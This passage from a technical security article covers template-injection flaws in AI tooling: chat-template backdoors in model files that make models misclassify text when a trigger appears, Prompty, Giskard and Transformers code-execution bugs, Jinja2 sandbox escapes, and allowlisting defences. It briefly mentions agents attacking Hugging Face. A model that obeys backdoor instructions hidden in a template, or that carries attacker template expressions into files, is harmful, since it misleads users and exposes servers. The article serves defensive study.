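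Defences against prompt injection made little difference. One encloses text from emails and web pages in delimiters to mark it as text the model should not obey. It had no measurable effect because the hidden instruction arrives in the system message, outside the delimiters. On another benchmark, a defence cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

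In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler design. Their template adds the same instruction to every prompt and relies on the model to look for the trigger. The instruction might tell the model to call any review positive if it contains the letters "cf". An operator who logs the finished prompts could find this instruction in all of them, whereas in Fogel and colleagues' design the log would look normal until somebody used the trigger phrase.

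Leaving the condition to the model also makes the attack less reliable. Wang and colleagues tried it on six open models and five text-classification datasets. Llama-3.1-70B put 99.6% of triggered film reviews in the attacker's category. Mistral-Small did so with only 16.6% of triggered product reviews, which is no better than chance with six categories. In the datasets with two categories, half of the test items already belonged in the attacker's category, so a 50% success rate means the attack had no effect.

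Wang and colleagues also report success rates above 90% on three models accessed as closed services, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. They couldn't replace those models' templates, so they put the instruction in the system prompt. These results show that the models follow such an instruction, but not that an attacker could get one into a closed service.

Hugging Face's scans did not flag either group's templates. The scanners look for malware and for file formats that run code when a program loads them, not for extra sentences in a prompt. Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to judge each of 40 malicious templates five times, and it never flagged 35 of them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might do much better.

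Fogel and colleagues published a tool that compares the template in a GGUF file with the one from the model's original developer. Added lines show up immediately, however well the attacker has disguised them. The tool also flags harmless changes, including the deliberate edits that many organisations make to their templates.

Neither company that Fogel and colleagues contacted in June 2025 agreed to change anything. Hugging Face decided that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on personal computers, replied that users are responsible for the models they download. This is partly right, because a malicious publisher could also train the behaviour into the weights, where no template check would find it. But anybody can edit a template without the skill and computing power that training requires. A template is also readable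 text, so a platform could check it far more easily than the weights.

### Prompt files with code in both halves

Prompty is a Microsoft file format for storing prompts. A `.prompty` file has a block of settings at the top, called front matter, and a template for the prompt below it. In 2026, researchers reported two serious flaws in `@prompty/core`, Prompty's TypeScript package, one involving the front matter and the other involving the template.

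The package rendered the lower half with Nunjucks, a JavaScript engine whose syntax resembles Jinja2's. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-73299*, the package let templates read any property of any object. JavaScript objects have built-in properties much like Python's internal attributes, and a template can follow them to a function that runs text as code.

Corgea's *Prompty* warns developers whose applications render prompt files from the community, copied repositories or language models. The risk from language models is easy to overlook. If an application's own model writes a prompt file after reading a stranger's web page, the model may copy a template expression from the page into the file, and the application would then run it.

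The patched package passes only plain data to Nunjucks, blocks the built-in properties and stops templates from calling functions, according to SecureLayer7's *@prompty/core Server-Side Template Injection to Remote Code Execution*. Loops, conditions and simple placeholders still work, which is probably all most prompts need.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-53597* (2026) traces the flaw in the upper half to gray-matter, the library that read the settings. No template engine was involved. Front matter is normally YAML, but gray-matter also accepts JavaScript. If the block began with `---js`, gray-matter ran the contents while parsing the file, so even an application that only listed a prompt's settings, without rendering anything, would have run the code. Prompty's developers had not turned this feature off, and may not have known about it.

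Debian's *CVE-2026-53597* gives 2.0.0-beta.3 as the first version with safe front matter, but the template flaw remained until 2.0.0-beta.5. Users who updated to beta.3 for the front matter fix therefore still had an unrestricted template engine.

### A chat message that becomes a template

Templates in model files and prompt files are there on purpose, but some agent frameworks treated ordinary text from users as template source.

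Giskard Agents is part of an open-source Python project for testing AI agents. Its `chat()` method has a `message` parameter, to which a developer would naturally pass a user's message. GCVE's *GHSA-FRV4-X25R-588M* (2026) explains that the method rendered the message as a Jinja2 template without a sandbox. If a user sent `What is {{ 7*7 }}?`, the model would have received `What is 49?`. A malicious user could have used the same flaw to run code on the server.

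The names were a large part of the problem. Developers could already pass `chat()` a `MessageTemplate` object when they wanted a template, so treating plain strings as plain text would have been safer and less surprising. OSV's *CVE-2026-34172* lists 0.3.4 and 1.0.2b1 as the fixed versions.

PraisonAI, a framework for teams of agents, had a template injection flaw in a tool that creates files. According to Corgea's *PraisonAI has Template Injection in Agent Tool Definitions*, the tool ran the file's content through a template engine. If an application passed a user's instructions to the tool, the engine evaluated any expressions in them. Corgea also blames automatic approval in the runtime, the part that carries out the agents' actions.

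Rendering the content would have corrupted some files even without an attacker. An agent writing a tutorial on Jinja2 would have saved `49` where the tutorial should contain `{{ 7*7 }}`. Corgea describes the fault as missing escaping, but a tool for creating files could write the content without rendering it. The developers fixed the flaw in version 4.5.115, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-39891* (2026).

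Smaller packages have had the same problem. Aikido (2026), a security company, found it in ai-prompter, a Python library for building prompts, before the flaw had a CVE number. The developers moved to Jinja2's sandbox in version 0.4.0. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-2969* describes a similar flaw in the prompt templates of datapizza-ai 0.0.2. No fixed version is available yet.

The sandbox is a reasonable fix for ai-prompter, because a library for building prompts has to render templates. It would suit Giskard's `chat()` less well. It would make code execution much harder, but the template engine would still alter users' messages, and a user could still write a loop that kept the server busy.

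### Settings that name code

Some configuration files contain only the name of a piece of code, rather than a template or a program. If the software that reads the file looks up that name and runs whatever it finds, the file's author can still choose what runs.

In June 2026, the security company Pluto Security described such a flaw in Transformers. Much of the time needed to run the library's models goes to attention, the step that relates each part of the input to the others, so programmers write fast versions of it, called kernels, for particular graphics chips. Transformers can download a kernel from a Hugging Face repository. The library kept the name of the selected attention version in `_attn_implementation_internal`, a field meant for its own use.

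The Transformers library read settings from `config.json`, a file that comes with each model, and did not filter out internal fields. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-4372*, an attacker could set one of these fields to the name of their own repository. When somebody loaded the model with the usual function, `from_pretrained()`, Transformers downloaded Python code from that repository and ran it with the user's permissions, so the model's own files did not have to contain any code.

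This worked even if the user had set `trust_remote_code=False`. That setting controls whether Transformers runs Python files that a publisher supplies to define an unusual model. It did not block kernels, which Transformers downloaded and imported through a separate route. The setting applied only where the library's programmers had added a check, though its name suggests that it covers all code from elsewhere. Adding the kernel route in version 4.56.0 therefore weakened the protection without any change to the setting itself.

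Tenable lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. Pluto Security limits the flaw to versions from 4.56.0 up to 5.3.0, on machines with the separate `kernels` package. The narrower range is more convincing, because versions before 4.56.0 had no kernel route to exploit. Hugging Face released the fixed version on 4 March 2026. VPN Central's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE Flaw Can Run Code Through Malicious Model Configs* dates the public disclosure to 4 June, so users had three months to update before the details came out, but little reason to hurry.

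Hydra, a Python framework for managing configurations, lets a file name code by design. A field called `_target_` holds the name of a function or class, and the other fields hold its arguments:

```
_target_: datetime.date
year: 2026
month: 7
day: 11
```

If a program passes this to `hydra.utils.instantiate()`, Hydra finds Python's `date` class, calls it with the three numbers and returns the date. Researchers like this because they can replace a component of an experiment without editing the program. However, Hydra accepts the name of any function that Python can import, including functions that run commands.

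Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found three AI libraries that passed a downloaded model's metadata to this function. They were NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's time-series forecasting library Uni2TS, and FlexTok, an image-processing library from Apple and a Swiss university. In each case, the model's publisher controlled the `_target_` field, and the code named there ran when somebody loaded the model.

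Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-EXDIR-101* includes Safetensors among the formats whose metadata can carry Hydra targets. Safetensors was designed to let people load weights without running code, and reading the weights is safe. The danger arises when a library also reads the metadata and calls the function named there.

A ban on remote code in every download would not have helped either, because the attacker sends only a name and some arguments. The function with that name is already on the victim's machine as part of Python or an installed package.

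The developers of all three libraries had fixed the flaws by mid-2025, and nobody had seen an attack by that December, according to TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked*. NVIDIA's fix is in NeMo 2.3.2, according to Q-Feeds. These fixes did not protect other programs that pass downloaded metadata to Hydra.

Hydra itself later received a CVE. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-68508* describes the flaw as the lack of any limit on which functions `instantiate()` may call. Hydra's maintainers could object, as The HDF Group did about HDF5, that their library worked as designed. The CVE lets scanning tools warn people about the flaw, which the tools couldn't do for fsspec's old template handling. But the tools will also warn people who only load configurations they wrote themselves.

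## Sandboxed template engines and how they have been escaped

Developers who find an unrestricted Jinja2 call in their code often fix it by turning on Jinja2's sandbox, a mode that blocks some template operations. SGLang, ai-prompter and fsspec did this, as did Giskard Agents, according to OSV. The change can be as small as one line, because a program can use `SandboxedEnvironment` wherever it used `Environment`. Jinja's official documentation, *Sandbox*, presents the class as a way to render untrusted templates but warns that it is not "a solution for perfect security".

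### How the sandbox checks an expression

In a sandboxed environment, the Python code that Jinja2 generates from a template sends attribute lookups and function calls through a check. This program renders one template that passes and one that fails:

```python
from jinja2.sandbox import SandboxedEnvironment
env = SandboxedEnvironment()
func = lambda: "north"

env.from_string("{{ name.upper() }}").render(name="north")
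# 'NORTH'

env.from_string("{{ func.__code__.co_code }}").render(func=func)
# SecurityError: access to attribute '__code__' of 'function' object is unsafe.
```

Jinja2 handles `name.upper()` in four steps:

1. It reads `upper` from the text `north` and gets a method.
2. It checks whether the method is `format` or `format_map`, two text methods that need special treatment. `upper` is neither.
3. It passes the object, the name and the value to `is_safe_attribute()`. By default, this function refuses names that begin with an underscore, and also some internal Python attributes that don't, such as `mro`, which leads to the classes that a class inherits from. `upper` passes.
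4. It passes the method to `is_safe_callable()`, which accepts any function that nobody has marked as unsafe, and then calls it.

The lookup of `func.__code__` fails at step 3. Jinja2 returns a placeholder instead of the attribute and raises a `SecurityError` when the template tries to read `co_code` from it. With default settings, a template that only prints `func.__code__` produces blank text and no error, so an operator who searches the logs for security errors will miss some probing.

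The underscore rule is effective because nearly all the internal attributes that lead from a harmless object to a module's global variables start with underscores, so most attack expressions fail within a step or two. The sandbox doesn't check arithmetic by default, so `{{ 7*7 }}` still returns 49, and a tester who gets that answer can't tell whether a sandbox is on.

Jinja2 reads an attribute before checking whether the template may access it. This rarely matters, but Python lets programmers define attributes that run a function when read. That function runs even if Jinja2 then withholds the result. fsspec had the same problem when it rendered an offset before checking it.

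### What the immutable version adds

`ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment` applies the same checks and also stops templates from modifying lists, sets and dictionaries. For example, if a worker passes one dictionary of settings to every template it renders, the immutable version blocks a template from calling `settings.clear()`, which in the ordinary sandbox would empty the dictionary for every later template.

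The list of methods that Jinja's immutable sandbox forbids had gaps for a long time. According to *Changes*, Jinja's release log, the sandbox only began to refuse `clear` and `pop` on lists in version 3.1.5, in December 2024. The immutable version is the better choice for a service that renders templates from many people, since it helps keep one template from tampering with another's data. However, it doesn't make it any harder for a template to get from reading an attribute to running a command.

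### Long loops and dangerous objects

A short template can produce an enormous output or keep a processor busy for days. The source code that Mozilla hosts shows that the sandbox limits the size of a range, the usual way to count in a loop. But the limit applies to each range separately, and nested loops multiply the number of repetitions. A programmer can also turn off individual operators, such as exponentiation, which can produce very large numbers from a few characters.

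Jinja's documentation advises operators to limit the application's processor time and memory, which has to be done from outside the template engine. The limits need to cover compilation as well as rendering, because Jinja's optimizer evaluates constant expressions during compilation.

The application can also pass a dangerous object to a template. If a worker passes in a `dataset` object with a `delete()` method, the template can call `{{ dataset.delete() }}`, because `delete` is an ordinary name and the sandbox doesn't check what the method does. The programmer can mark the method with Jinja2's `unsafe` decorator, but has to remember to mark every such method. It is simpler to pass the dataset's name and row count as plain text and numbers.

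GCVE lists a 2025 flaw in ERPNext, an open-source program for running a business. Its contract templates ran in a sandbox but could still call a database function that ERPNext had made available to them, so the flaw was in ERPNext rather than Jinja2.

### Format strings in 2016 and 2019

Most escapes from Jinja2's sandbox have involved Python's `format()` method, which fills gaps in a piece of text:

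```python
"Station: {0.name}".format(station)
# 'Station: North'
```

In a format string such as `{0.name}`, the dot makes Python read the attribute `name` from the first value. `format()` therefore has its own small expression language, which a template can use by calling `format()` on a string. Jinja2's sandbox used to process this as only a string and a call to a method with a harmless name. Python then read the attributes without any check by the sandbox, so the template could reach attributes whose names begin with underscores.

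Jinja 2.8.1, released in December 2016, fixed this by applying the sandbox's rules inside format strings too. The release notes describe the flaw as an information leak.

Python strings also have a `format_map()` method, which uses the same expression language but takes its values from a dictionary. The 2016 fix missed this method, and it stayed uncovered until version 2.10.1 in April 2019. This time the release notes mention code execution. A format string can't call a function directly, but it can read an attribute, and that can run code if the object computes the attribute's value when it is read.

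The developers had blocked one method by name, but for more than two years templates could still escape the sandbox through another method that did the same thing.

### A stored method and a filter

A filter is a function that a template applies with a vertical bar, as in `{{ name|upper }}`. Jinja2 includes many filters, and applications can add their own in Python.

Until late 2024, Jinja2's sandbox checked for `format()` only when a template called it. A template could avoid this check by storing the method and passing it to a filter that called it. The filter is ordinary Python code, so its calls don't go through the sandbox. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1475* (2026) notes that none of Jinja2's built-in filters makes such a call, so the flaw (CVE-2024-56326) affected only applications with a custom filter that did.

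*sandbox indirect calls to str.format* (Lydxn, 2024) moved the sandbox's check from calls to `format` to lookups of it. When a template looks up `format` on a string, Jinja2 now returns a wrapped version that follows the sandbox's rules whatever calls it. This is a better design because a template must look up a method before passing it to anything. Jinja2 3.1.5 included the fix.

AlHamdan and Staicu found a similar weakness outside template engines. They tested six sandbox systems by tracking the references that trusted and untrusted code exchanged, and found eight new ways to escape them.

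The new check in Jinja2 covered only lookups that went through it, and the built-in `attr` filter did its own lookup. This filter reads an attribute whose name the template supplies as text, so `name|attr("upper")` does the same as `name.upper`. It called `is_safe_attribute()`, which accepts `format` because the name has no underscore, but it skipped the step that adds the wrapper, so the template got the original, unprotected method. The attack needed no custom filter, and according to NVD's *CVE-2025-27516*, it let an attacker who controlled a template run arbitrary Python code.

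The previous repair, Lydxn's patch, probably made this escape easier because it removed the old check on calls, which would have caught the unprotected method when the template called it. Keeping both checks would have been much safer, though slightly redundant. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1471* (2026) nevertheless lists every version before 3.1.6 as vulnerable, back to the first release candidate of 2008.

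*attr filter uses env.getattr* (Lord, 2025) replaced the lookup code in Jinja2's `attr` filter with the environment's own. Jinja2 3.1.6 came out with this change the same day, 5 March 2025.

### A template name that became Python code

Version 3.1.5 also fixed a separate flaw in Jinja2's compiler, which writes the template's name into some of the error messages in the Python code it generates. Those messages could be f-strings, which are Python strings in which anything between braces is code. The compiler did not escape the name, so braces in it could add Python code to the program.

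Jinja2 joined an outsider's text to a program before compiling it, which is the same mistake that causes template injection. The sandbox checks what a template does, but this code was never part of the template. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1472* (2026) describes the flaw (CVE-2024-56201) as working whether or not the sandbox is on.

The attacker must control both the template's name and its content. A service that saves uploaded templates under their original names could well be exposed, but a loader that passes a configuration field to `from_string()` is not, because a string has no file name.

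### Old flaws with new numbers

Operators may have seen these three flaws reported as new in the summer of 2026. On 7 July, OSV published entries for them with 2026 numbers:

| Entry | Earlier number | What the attacker used | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| PYSEC-2026-1475 | CVE-2024-56326 | A stored `format` method and a custom filter | 3.1.5 |
| PYSEC-2026-1472 | CVE-2024-56201 | The template's file name | 3.1.5 |
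| PYSEC-2026-1471 | CVE-2025-27516 | The `attr` filter | 3.1.6 |

The dates fall just before the Hugging Face intrusion, but there is no sign of a connection. The agents did not need to escape a sandbox because their template expression ran without one.

OSV lists the file name flaw as high severity (8.8) on the older of two common scales and medium severity (5.4) on the newer one. A scanner set to report only high-severity flaws might therefore miss it if it uses the newer scale.

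Version 3.1.6 was still the newest Jinja2 release in June 2026. Operators need to check which version of Jinja2 is installed separately from the version of the package that calls it. Upgrading fsspec, for example, adds the call to `SandboxedEnvironment`, but the sandbox comes from the installed version of Jinja2.

### A search for similar flaws in PHP engines

Many template engines generate program code from templates, so they could have flaws like the one with Jinja2's file names. In *Remote Code Execution from SSTI in the Sandbox*, Zhao, Zhang and Yang (2023) searched for such flaws, which they call "template escape", in seven popular engines for the PHP programming language. Smarty, for example, copied block names into comments in the PHP it generated, so a name containing the characters that end a comment could put code after the comment.

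Public records held only two such flaws at the time, both in Smarty. Zhao and colleagues suspected that there were more, and built a tool called TEFuzz to find them. It works as follows:

1. It collects sample templates from an engine's documentation and test files. There were 1,728 usable samples in all.
2. It inserts a marker word at every position in each sample and searches the generated PHP for the marker. This shows which parts of a template end up in the code.
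3. At those positions, it inserts each of 134 characters and sequences that could disrupt PHP code. If the generated file then causes an error or changes its structure, the inserted text has escaped.
4. It tries to extend each escape into a template that runs a simple test command.

The third step required 546,893 modified templates. TEFuzz reduced the results to 170 distinct cases, and Zhao and colleagues confirmed by hand that they came from 135 separate bugs. The sandboxes were on throughout. Mustache has no sandbox because its templates can't call PHP functions.

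| Engine | Bugs found | Bugs that ran a command |
|---|---|---|
| Latte | 49 | 24 |
| Dwoo | 38 | 2 |
| ThinkPHP | 34 | 15 |
| Fenom | 10 | 10 |
| Smarty | 3 | 3 |
| Mustache | 1 | 1 |
| Twig | 0 | 0 |

The other 80 bugs did not run a command because the engine rejected the longer template TEFuzz had built. Zhao and colleagues think a skilled attacker could adapt some of these templates.

In 120 of the 135 cases, the engine had not properly checked names and other elements when it read the template. Latte, for instance, accepted slashes and semicolons in variable names, then used those names in the PHP code. In the remaining 15 cases, the engine checked the template but did not escape everything when it wrote the code. Twig was the only engine that escaped text according to where it would appear, which is probably why TEFuzz found nothing in Twig. The Mustache result shows that even a very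 limited template language is unsafe if the engine translates it carelessly.

The figures are more likely too low than too high, because TEFuzz can test only the features that appear in its samples, and it had only 17 samples for Mustache. They are little help in estimating how many such bugs Jinja2 has. Zhao and colleagues mention finding template escapes in Python engines too in an early study, but they give no names or numbers.

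The researchers also looked at 18 applications that use the vulnerable engines. In six, they found a way to supply a template, usually because editing templates was a normal feature. They ran commands in all six using the escapes that TEFuzz had found.

### Escapes reported in 2026

Jinjava, an engine from the marketing software company HubSpot, renders Jinja templates in Java programs and has its own sandbox. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25526* (2026), published in February, describes a sandbox bypass that let a template create arbitrary Java objects and read files. The advisory locates the bypass in `ForTag`, which, judging by its name, is the code for loops, so this escape may again have used an ordinary feature of the template language.

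MITRE's *CVE-2026-25526* lists the fixed versions as 2.7.6 and 2.8.3. Two days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no attacks using the flaw, but judged that such attacks could be automated.

In April, JetBrains disclosed that a user with high privileges could run code in its issue tracker, YouTrack, by bypassing a sandbox. The entry in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* does not identify the sandbox, so the sandbox may not belong to a template engine.

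### A fallback that bypassed the sandbox

ContextForge is a gateway for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to reach outside tools and data. It also stores users' prompt templates. Before version 1.0.0, it rendered them in an unrestricted Jinja2 environment, according to Kodem's *GHSA-VWF3-4XXJ-QG6H*. Anyone with permission to create or edit prompts could therefore run commands on the gateway, which might serve many organisations at once.

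The maintainers switched to `SandboxedEnvironment` in April 2026. However, the function that rendered prompts had a second part. In simplified form, with the sandbox in place, it was:

```python
try:
    return env.from_string(template).render(**arguments)
except Exception:
    return template.format(**arguments)
```

When Jinja2 couldn't render a template, ContextForge tried Python's `format()` instead, which has no sandbox. The sandbox refuses a template by raising a `SecurityError`, and the code handled this like any other error, so it passed the refused text to `format()`. The fallback was presumably meant to support prompts with single braces. It looks like sensible error handling, since Jinja's documentation recommends catching errors from sandboxed templates so that the application doesn't crash.

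The damage was probably small, because ContextForge passed only text values to `format()`. Other applications pass more complex objects. LangChain, a framework for building applications with language models, had a flaw that let format-style prompts read the internal attributes of any value the application supplied, according to an advisory that CIRCL reproduces. The demonstration revealed only a class name, but the flaw could have exposed a password if one of the objects held it.

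Sources disagree on when ContextForge closed this gap. SecureLayer7's *mcp-contextforge-gateway Server-Side Template Injection (SSTI) leading to RCE* attributes both the sandbox and a guard on the fallback to version 1.0.0. The maintainers' review, which Kodem reproduces, attributes the guard to version 1.0.3. The maintainers are more likely to be right about their own code, so 1.0.3 is the safer minimum, even though the official advisory treats 1.0.0 as fixed.

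The fix is to handle `SecurityError` separately and stop. Reviewers should look for the same pattern wherever a program has two ways to render a template, including a "compatibility mode" added years before the sandbox.

ContextForge also had a separate server for running Python code in a sandbox, which attackers could escape through Python's `getattr` function, according to HOL, which publishes a feed of vulnerability records. Like Jinja2's `attr` filter, `getattr` reads an attribute whose name is given as text. The flaw (CVE-2026-53710) has the maximum severity score of 10.

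### How far to trust a template sandbox

The best evidence that sandboxes help comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found new ways to escape them. They call sandbox mode "quite effective", and their tests support this. CMS Made Simple, a program for managing websites, had a known template injection in versions 1 and 2. In version 1, an attacker could use it to run commands directly. Version 2 turned on Smarty's sandbox, and the same injection was of little use until Zhao and colleagues combined it with one of their new escapes.

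An up-to-date sandbox would probably have made the July attack on Hugging Face harder too. The agents would have needed an unknown flaw in Jinja2 to run commands through a template, but the sandbox would not have stopped the HDF5 file read.

The record is less reassuring about attackers willing to look for a new flaw. Jinja2's maintainers closed escapes in 2016, 2019, 2024 and 2025, and in each of those years at least one escape used Python's string formatting. Jinja2's source code is public, so an attacker can try thousands of expressions on their own computer and upload only the one that works. A limit on uploads would not slow that search. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were persistent enough to carry out such a search.

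The sandbox runs inside the worker's process, so one overlooked escape route can give the template all of the worker's permissions. An operator can reasonably expect an up-to-date sandbox to stop known attack expressions, but should not rely on it to protect valuable credentials in the same process.

Programmers can make Jinja2's sandbox much stricter than its default. If templates need only a station's name and a year, they can override `is_safe_attribute()` to accept only those two names. Judging by the patches, this would have blocked both `format()` escapes of 2024 and 2025, because each began by looking up a method that such templates never need. It would not have blocked the file name flaw, which bypassed attribute lookup.

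## Allowlisting and refusing to render

A template sandbox limits what an untrusted expression can do when the engine evaluates it. An operator can also block untrusted expressions before they reach the engine, or allow only a few harmless kinds. There are five common ways to do this, and the stricter ones leave legitimate users with fewer features.

The offset field from the weather archive shows how they differ. Suppose `readings.nc` is 6,000 bytes long, so an offset must be a whole number between 0 and 6,000. An uploader might write the number `1000`, the formula `{{ (i + 1) * 1000 }}` or the tester's expression `{{ 7*7 }}`. When `i` is 2, the loader gets these results:

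| Design | `1000` | `{{ (i + 1) * 1000 }}` | `{{ 7*7 }}` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal text only | 1000 | Refused | Refused |
| Type and range check before rendering | 1000 | Refused | Refused |
| Plain name substitution | 1000 | Refused | Refused |
| A few kinds of syntax-tree node | 1000 | 3000 | 49 |
| Full templates from trusted authors | 1000 | 3000 from a trusted author, otherwise refused | 49 from a trusted author, otherwise refused |

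Every design that computes an offset also needs a range check on the result, because an honest author can get a formula wrong.

### Treating every field as literal text

The strictest loader never passes outside text to a template engine. It leaves `{{ 7*7 }}` as a nine-character string and reports an error if the field requires a number. In a text field, such as a station's name, the braces appear in the output.

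Uploaders lose all computed values but may not miss them much. Mergify, a company that automates work on proposed code changes, let its customers put Jinja2 templates in many fields of their configuration files. In *We put Jinja2 in our config for flexibility. Users wanted one variable*, Berdy (2026) reports a scan of 4,629 of those files. Only one of the 6,873 values in the label fields contained a template. Berdy doubts that customers had overlooked the feature, since they wrote loops and filters in other fields, such as commit messages. A dataset service could run the same count on the configurations it already hosts before deciding what to forbid.

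Treating a field as literal text fails if another program renders it later. It also doesn't restrict which paths a loader can open. `/proc/self/environ` contains no template syntax, but a loader that opens it will still disclose the worker's secrets.

### Checking the number before rendering

Some formats need templates in a few fields. The loader can decide in advance which fields those are and check all the others before the engine starts. For the offset, the check could be:

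```python
def read_offset(text, length, file_size):
    if not (text.isascii() and text.isdigit() and len(text) < 16):
        raise ValueError("offset must be a whole number")
    offset = int(text)
    if offset + length > file_size:
        raise ValueError("offset is outside the file")
    return offset
```

The code checks the characters before calling `int()` because Python's `int()` accepts more formats than people expect, such as `1_000`, which another program might read differently. The length needs its own check, and the last test includes it because a read of 1,000 bytes from offset 5,500 would run past the end of the file. The file's size should come from the storage system, since an uploader who could state the size could also set the limit.

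Honest uploaders can no longer use a formula, though a start value and a step size would replace it when the pieces are evenly spaced. The check fails if it misses any field that gets rendered. The old fsspec rendered four fields in each `gen` rule, so checking only the offset would have left the key, the address and the length open to injection. The loader should also pass on the number it checked rather than the original text, because a later step might render that text.

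### Replacing names and nothing else

A loader can support `readings_{{ year }}.csv` without a template engine:

```python
import re
values = {"station": "North", "year": "2026"}

def fill(text):
    return re.sub(r"\{\{ (\w+) \}\}", lambda m: values[m[1]], text)

fill("readings_{{ year }}.csv")   # 'readings_2026.csv'
fill("{{ 7*7 }}")                 # '{{ 7*7 }}'
```

The pattern matches only a single name between the braces, so both test expressions stay as text and then fail the number check. An unknown name causes an error. Python does not search the text it has just inserted, so any braces in a station's name stay unchanged.

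Mergify is moving some of its fields to an even narrower allowlist. In the fields that assign people to a code change, 531 of 551 uses were exactly `{{ author }}`, according to Berdy. When Mergify reads the file, it now recognises that string and looks up the author without using the template engine. Anything longer, such as `{{ author | lower }}`, still goes to the engine for now and triggers a warning. The company set 30 September 2026 as the date to start refusing templates in fields where this would not break working configurations. It can't yet delete the engine, because customers use real templates in messages.

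Berdy still defends offering the full engine first, arguing that a company can only learn from a short list of names how much demand there is for the names on it. This is a fair point about product design, but getting that information took Mergify years of hardening its sandbox and brought a steady stream of security reports.

Logic-less template languages, such as Mustache, allow slightly more than name substitution. A Mustache template can insert a named value and can repeat or omit a section, but it has no arithmetic or function calls. If the program looks up a dotted name such as `station.name` by reading attributes of Python objects instead of keys in a dictionary, a template may be able to reach internal attributes. LangChain's maintainers hardened their Mustache support when they fixed the same weakness in format-style prompts, according to the advisory that CIRCL reproduces.

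### Allowing a few kinds of expression

If uploaders really need the formula, the loader can parse it and inspect the syntax tree before anything runs. Jinja2's parser turns `{{ (i + 1) * 1000 }}` into:

```
Mul
  Add
    Name   i
    Const  1
  Const  1000
```

A checker needs only a list of permitted nodes:

```python
from jinja2 import Environment, nodes

allowed = {nodes.Output, nodes.TemplateData, nodes.Name,
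           nodes.Const, nodes.Add, nodes.Mul}

def check(text):
    tree = Environment().parse(text)
    for node in tree.find_all(nodes.Node):
        if type(node) not in allowed:
            raise ValueError("expression not allowed")
```

Reading an attribute and calling a function each have their own node, `Getattr` and `Call`. Neither node is on the allowlist, so the checker rejects both however the attacker spells the names.

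`{{ 7*7 }}` passes and gives 49, which is harmless here. It is a valid offset, and the uploader could have typed it directly.

The list above still allows too much. `Const` covers text as well as numbers, and multiplying text by a large number could fill the worker's memory. The checker should accept only small whole numbers as constants and only `i` as a name, and it should limit the length of the expression before parsing it. A dozen or so lines of code could then do the arithmetic directly from the tree, without compiling the template in Jinja2.

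This design also fails if the checker and the renderer use different settings. If the renderer has custom delimiters, for example, the checker may treat code as plain text. The allowlist also tends to grow as users ask for more filters and methods. Prompty's repair kept loops and conditions but blocked function calls, which suits prompts but allows far more than an offset needs.

### Trust marking in Ansible

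Ansible is a tool for configuring many servers at once. Its users write YAML files called playbooks, which rely heavily on Jinja2 templates, and run them from a control host. Banning templates would break these playbooks, so Ansible has to distinguish its users' templates from text that comes from other sources. That text includes whatever the managed servers send back, and a compromised server could send a template.

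Until 2025, Ansible treated every string as a possible template unless Ansible's code had put it in an "unsafe" wrapper. Any code that changed a wrapped string had to wrap the result again. Ansible acknowledges that this requirement led to many flaws that allowed remote code execution. One injection, CVE-2023-5764, involved conditions that contained templates. Ansible warned users that, after the fix in version 2.16.1, such conditions could fail if they used untrusted data.

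Ansible-core 2.19 reversed the rule and renders a string only if it is marked as coming from a trusted source. Ansible usually sets the mark automatically on templates in playbooks, roles (reusable sets of tasks), variable files and most of its built-in inventory plugins, which list the servers to manage. Authors of other plugins can set it with the `trust_as_template` function.

A string produced by rendering a template does not get the mark, but an existing trusted string that a template returns unchanged keeps it. Code that builds a new string from a marked one has to copy the mark explicitly. The main advantage of the new design is that forgetting this step stops the template from rendering, whereas the same mistake under the old rule could have let a stranger run code.

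If a managed server returns `{{ 7*7 }}` as an offset, Ansible doesn't evaluate it, though a trusted template can still insert the text as a value. This protection fails when someone marks an untrusted string as trusted. A plugin author frustrated by templates that don't render might apply `trust_as_template` to everything, including outside data. Ansible automatically marks strings in variable files as trusted, so an operator who saved a stranger's YAML as a variable file would probably make any templates in it trusted too.

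### What the change broke

By default, Ansible leaves an untrusted template unrendered and gives no warning. If a plugin loses a template's trust mark, the user may find braces in the finished configuration file and not know why. The experimental setting `_ANSIBLE_TEMPLAR_UNTRUSTED_TEMPLATE_BEHAVIOR` can produce a warning or an error instead, and is worth turning on while testing an upgrade.

The same release stopped people from putting templates inside expressions. The condition `1 + {{ value }} == 2` now causes an error, and the user has to write `1 + value == 2`. Some playbooks used a template to supply the comparison operator. Ansible's developers offer no replacement for that because they consider building expressions this way insecure.

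Conditions must now also return true or false. Previously, any non-empty text counted as true, so a condition with misplaced quotation marks could pass every time. *Templating changes*, a guide for users of Ansible 12 on Ansible's forum, presents the stricter rule as a way to catch tests that pass silently when they should fail. Users who can't fix their conditions at once can temporarily reduce the error to a warning.

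In *Core-2.19 templating changes*, a discussion on the same forum, one user cared about the new trust model, but only "in due time", and considered the work of upgrading the main problem. *CfgMgmtCamp 2026 discussion (2/12)*, a forum summary of talks at a configuration management conference, acknowledges that some of the problems around 2.19 were unnecessary. One of Ansible's collections of network plugins now runs its tests against the development version, which should reveal such problems before a release.

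### Two trust models in NVIDIA's Data Designer

Ansible decides whether to render each string, while Data Designer, NVIDIA's tool for generating datasets, uses one renderer for a whole run. Its configurations contain Jinja2 templates, for example for prompts. According to NVIDIA's *Security*, authors who run their own configurations can use the `NATIVE` renderer, which uses Jinja2's immutable sandbox and lets templates refer only to the dataset's own variables. For services that run other people's configurations, *Security* recommends `SECURE`, the default, which adds further restrictions to the same sandbox.

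| Restriction in `SECURE` | What an honest author loses |
|---|---|
| Converts values to plain JSON-compatible data first | Methods of richer Python objects |
| Allows a short list of filters | Defaults for missing values, joined lists |
| Refuses `import`, `macro`, `set`, `extends` and `block` | Reusable pieces and temporary variables |
| Refuses nested and recursive loops | A table built from rows and columns |
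| Allows at most 600 syntax-tree nodes and a depth of 10 | Long templates with many conditions |
| Refuses empty or very large output | An optional note that is sometimes blank |

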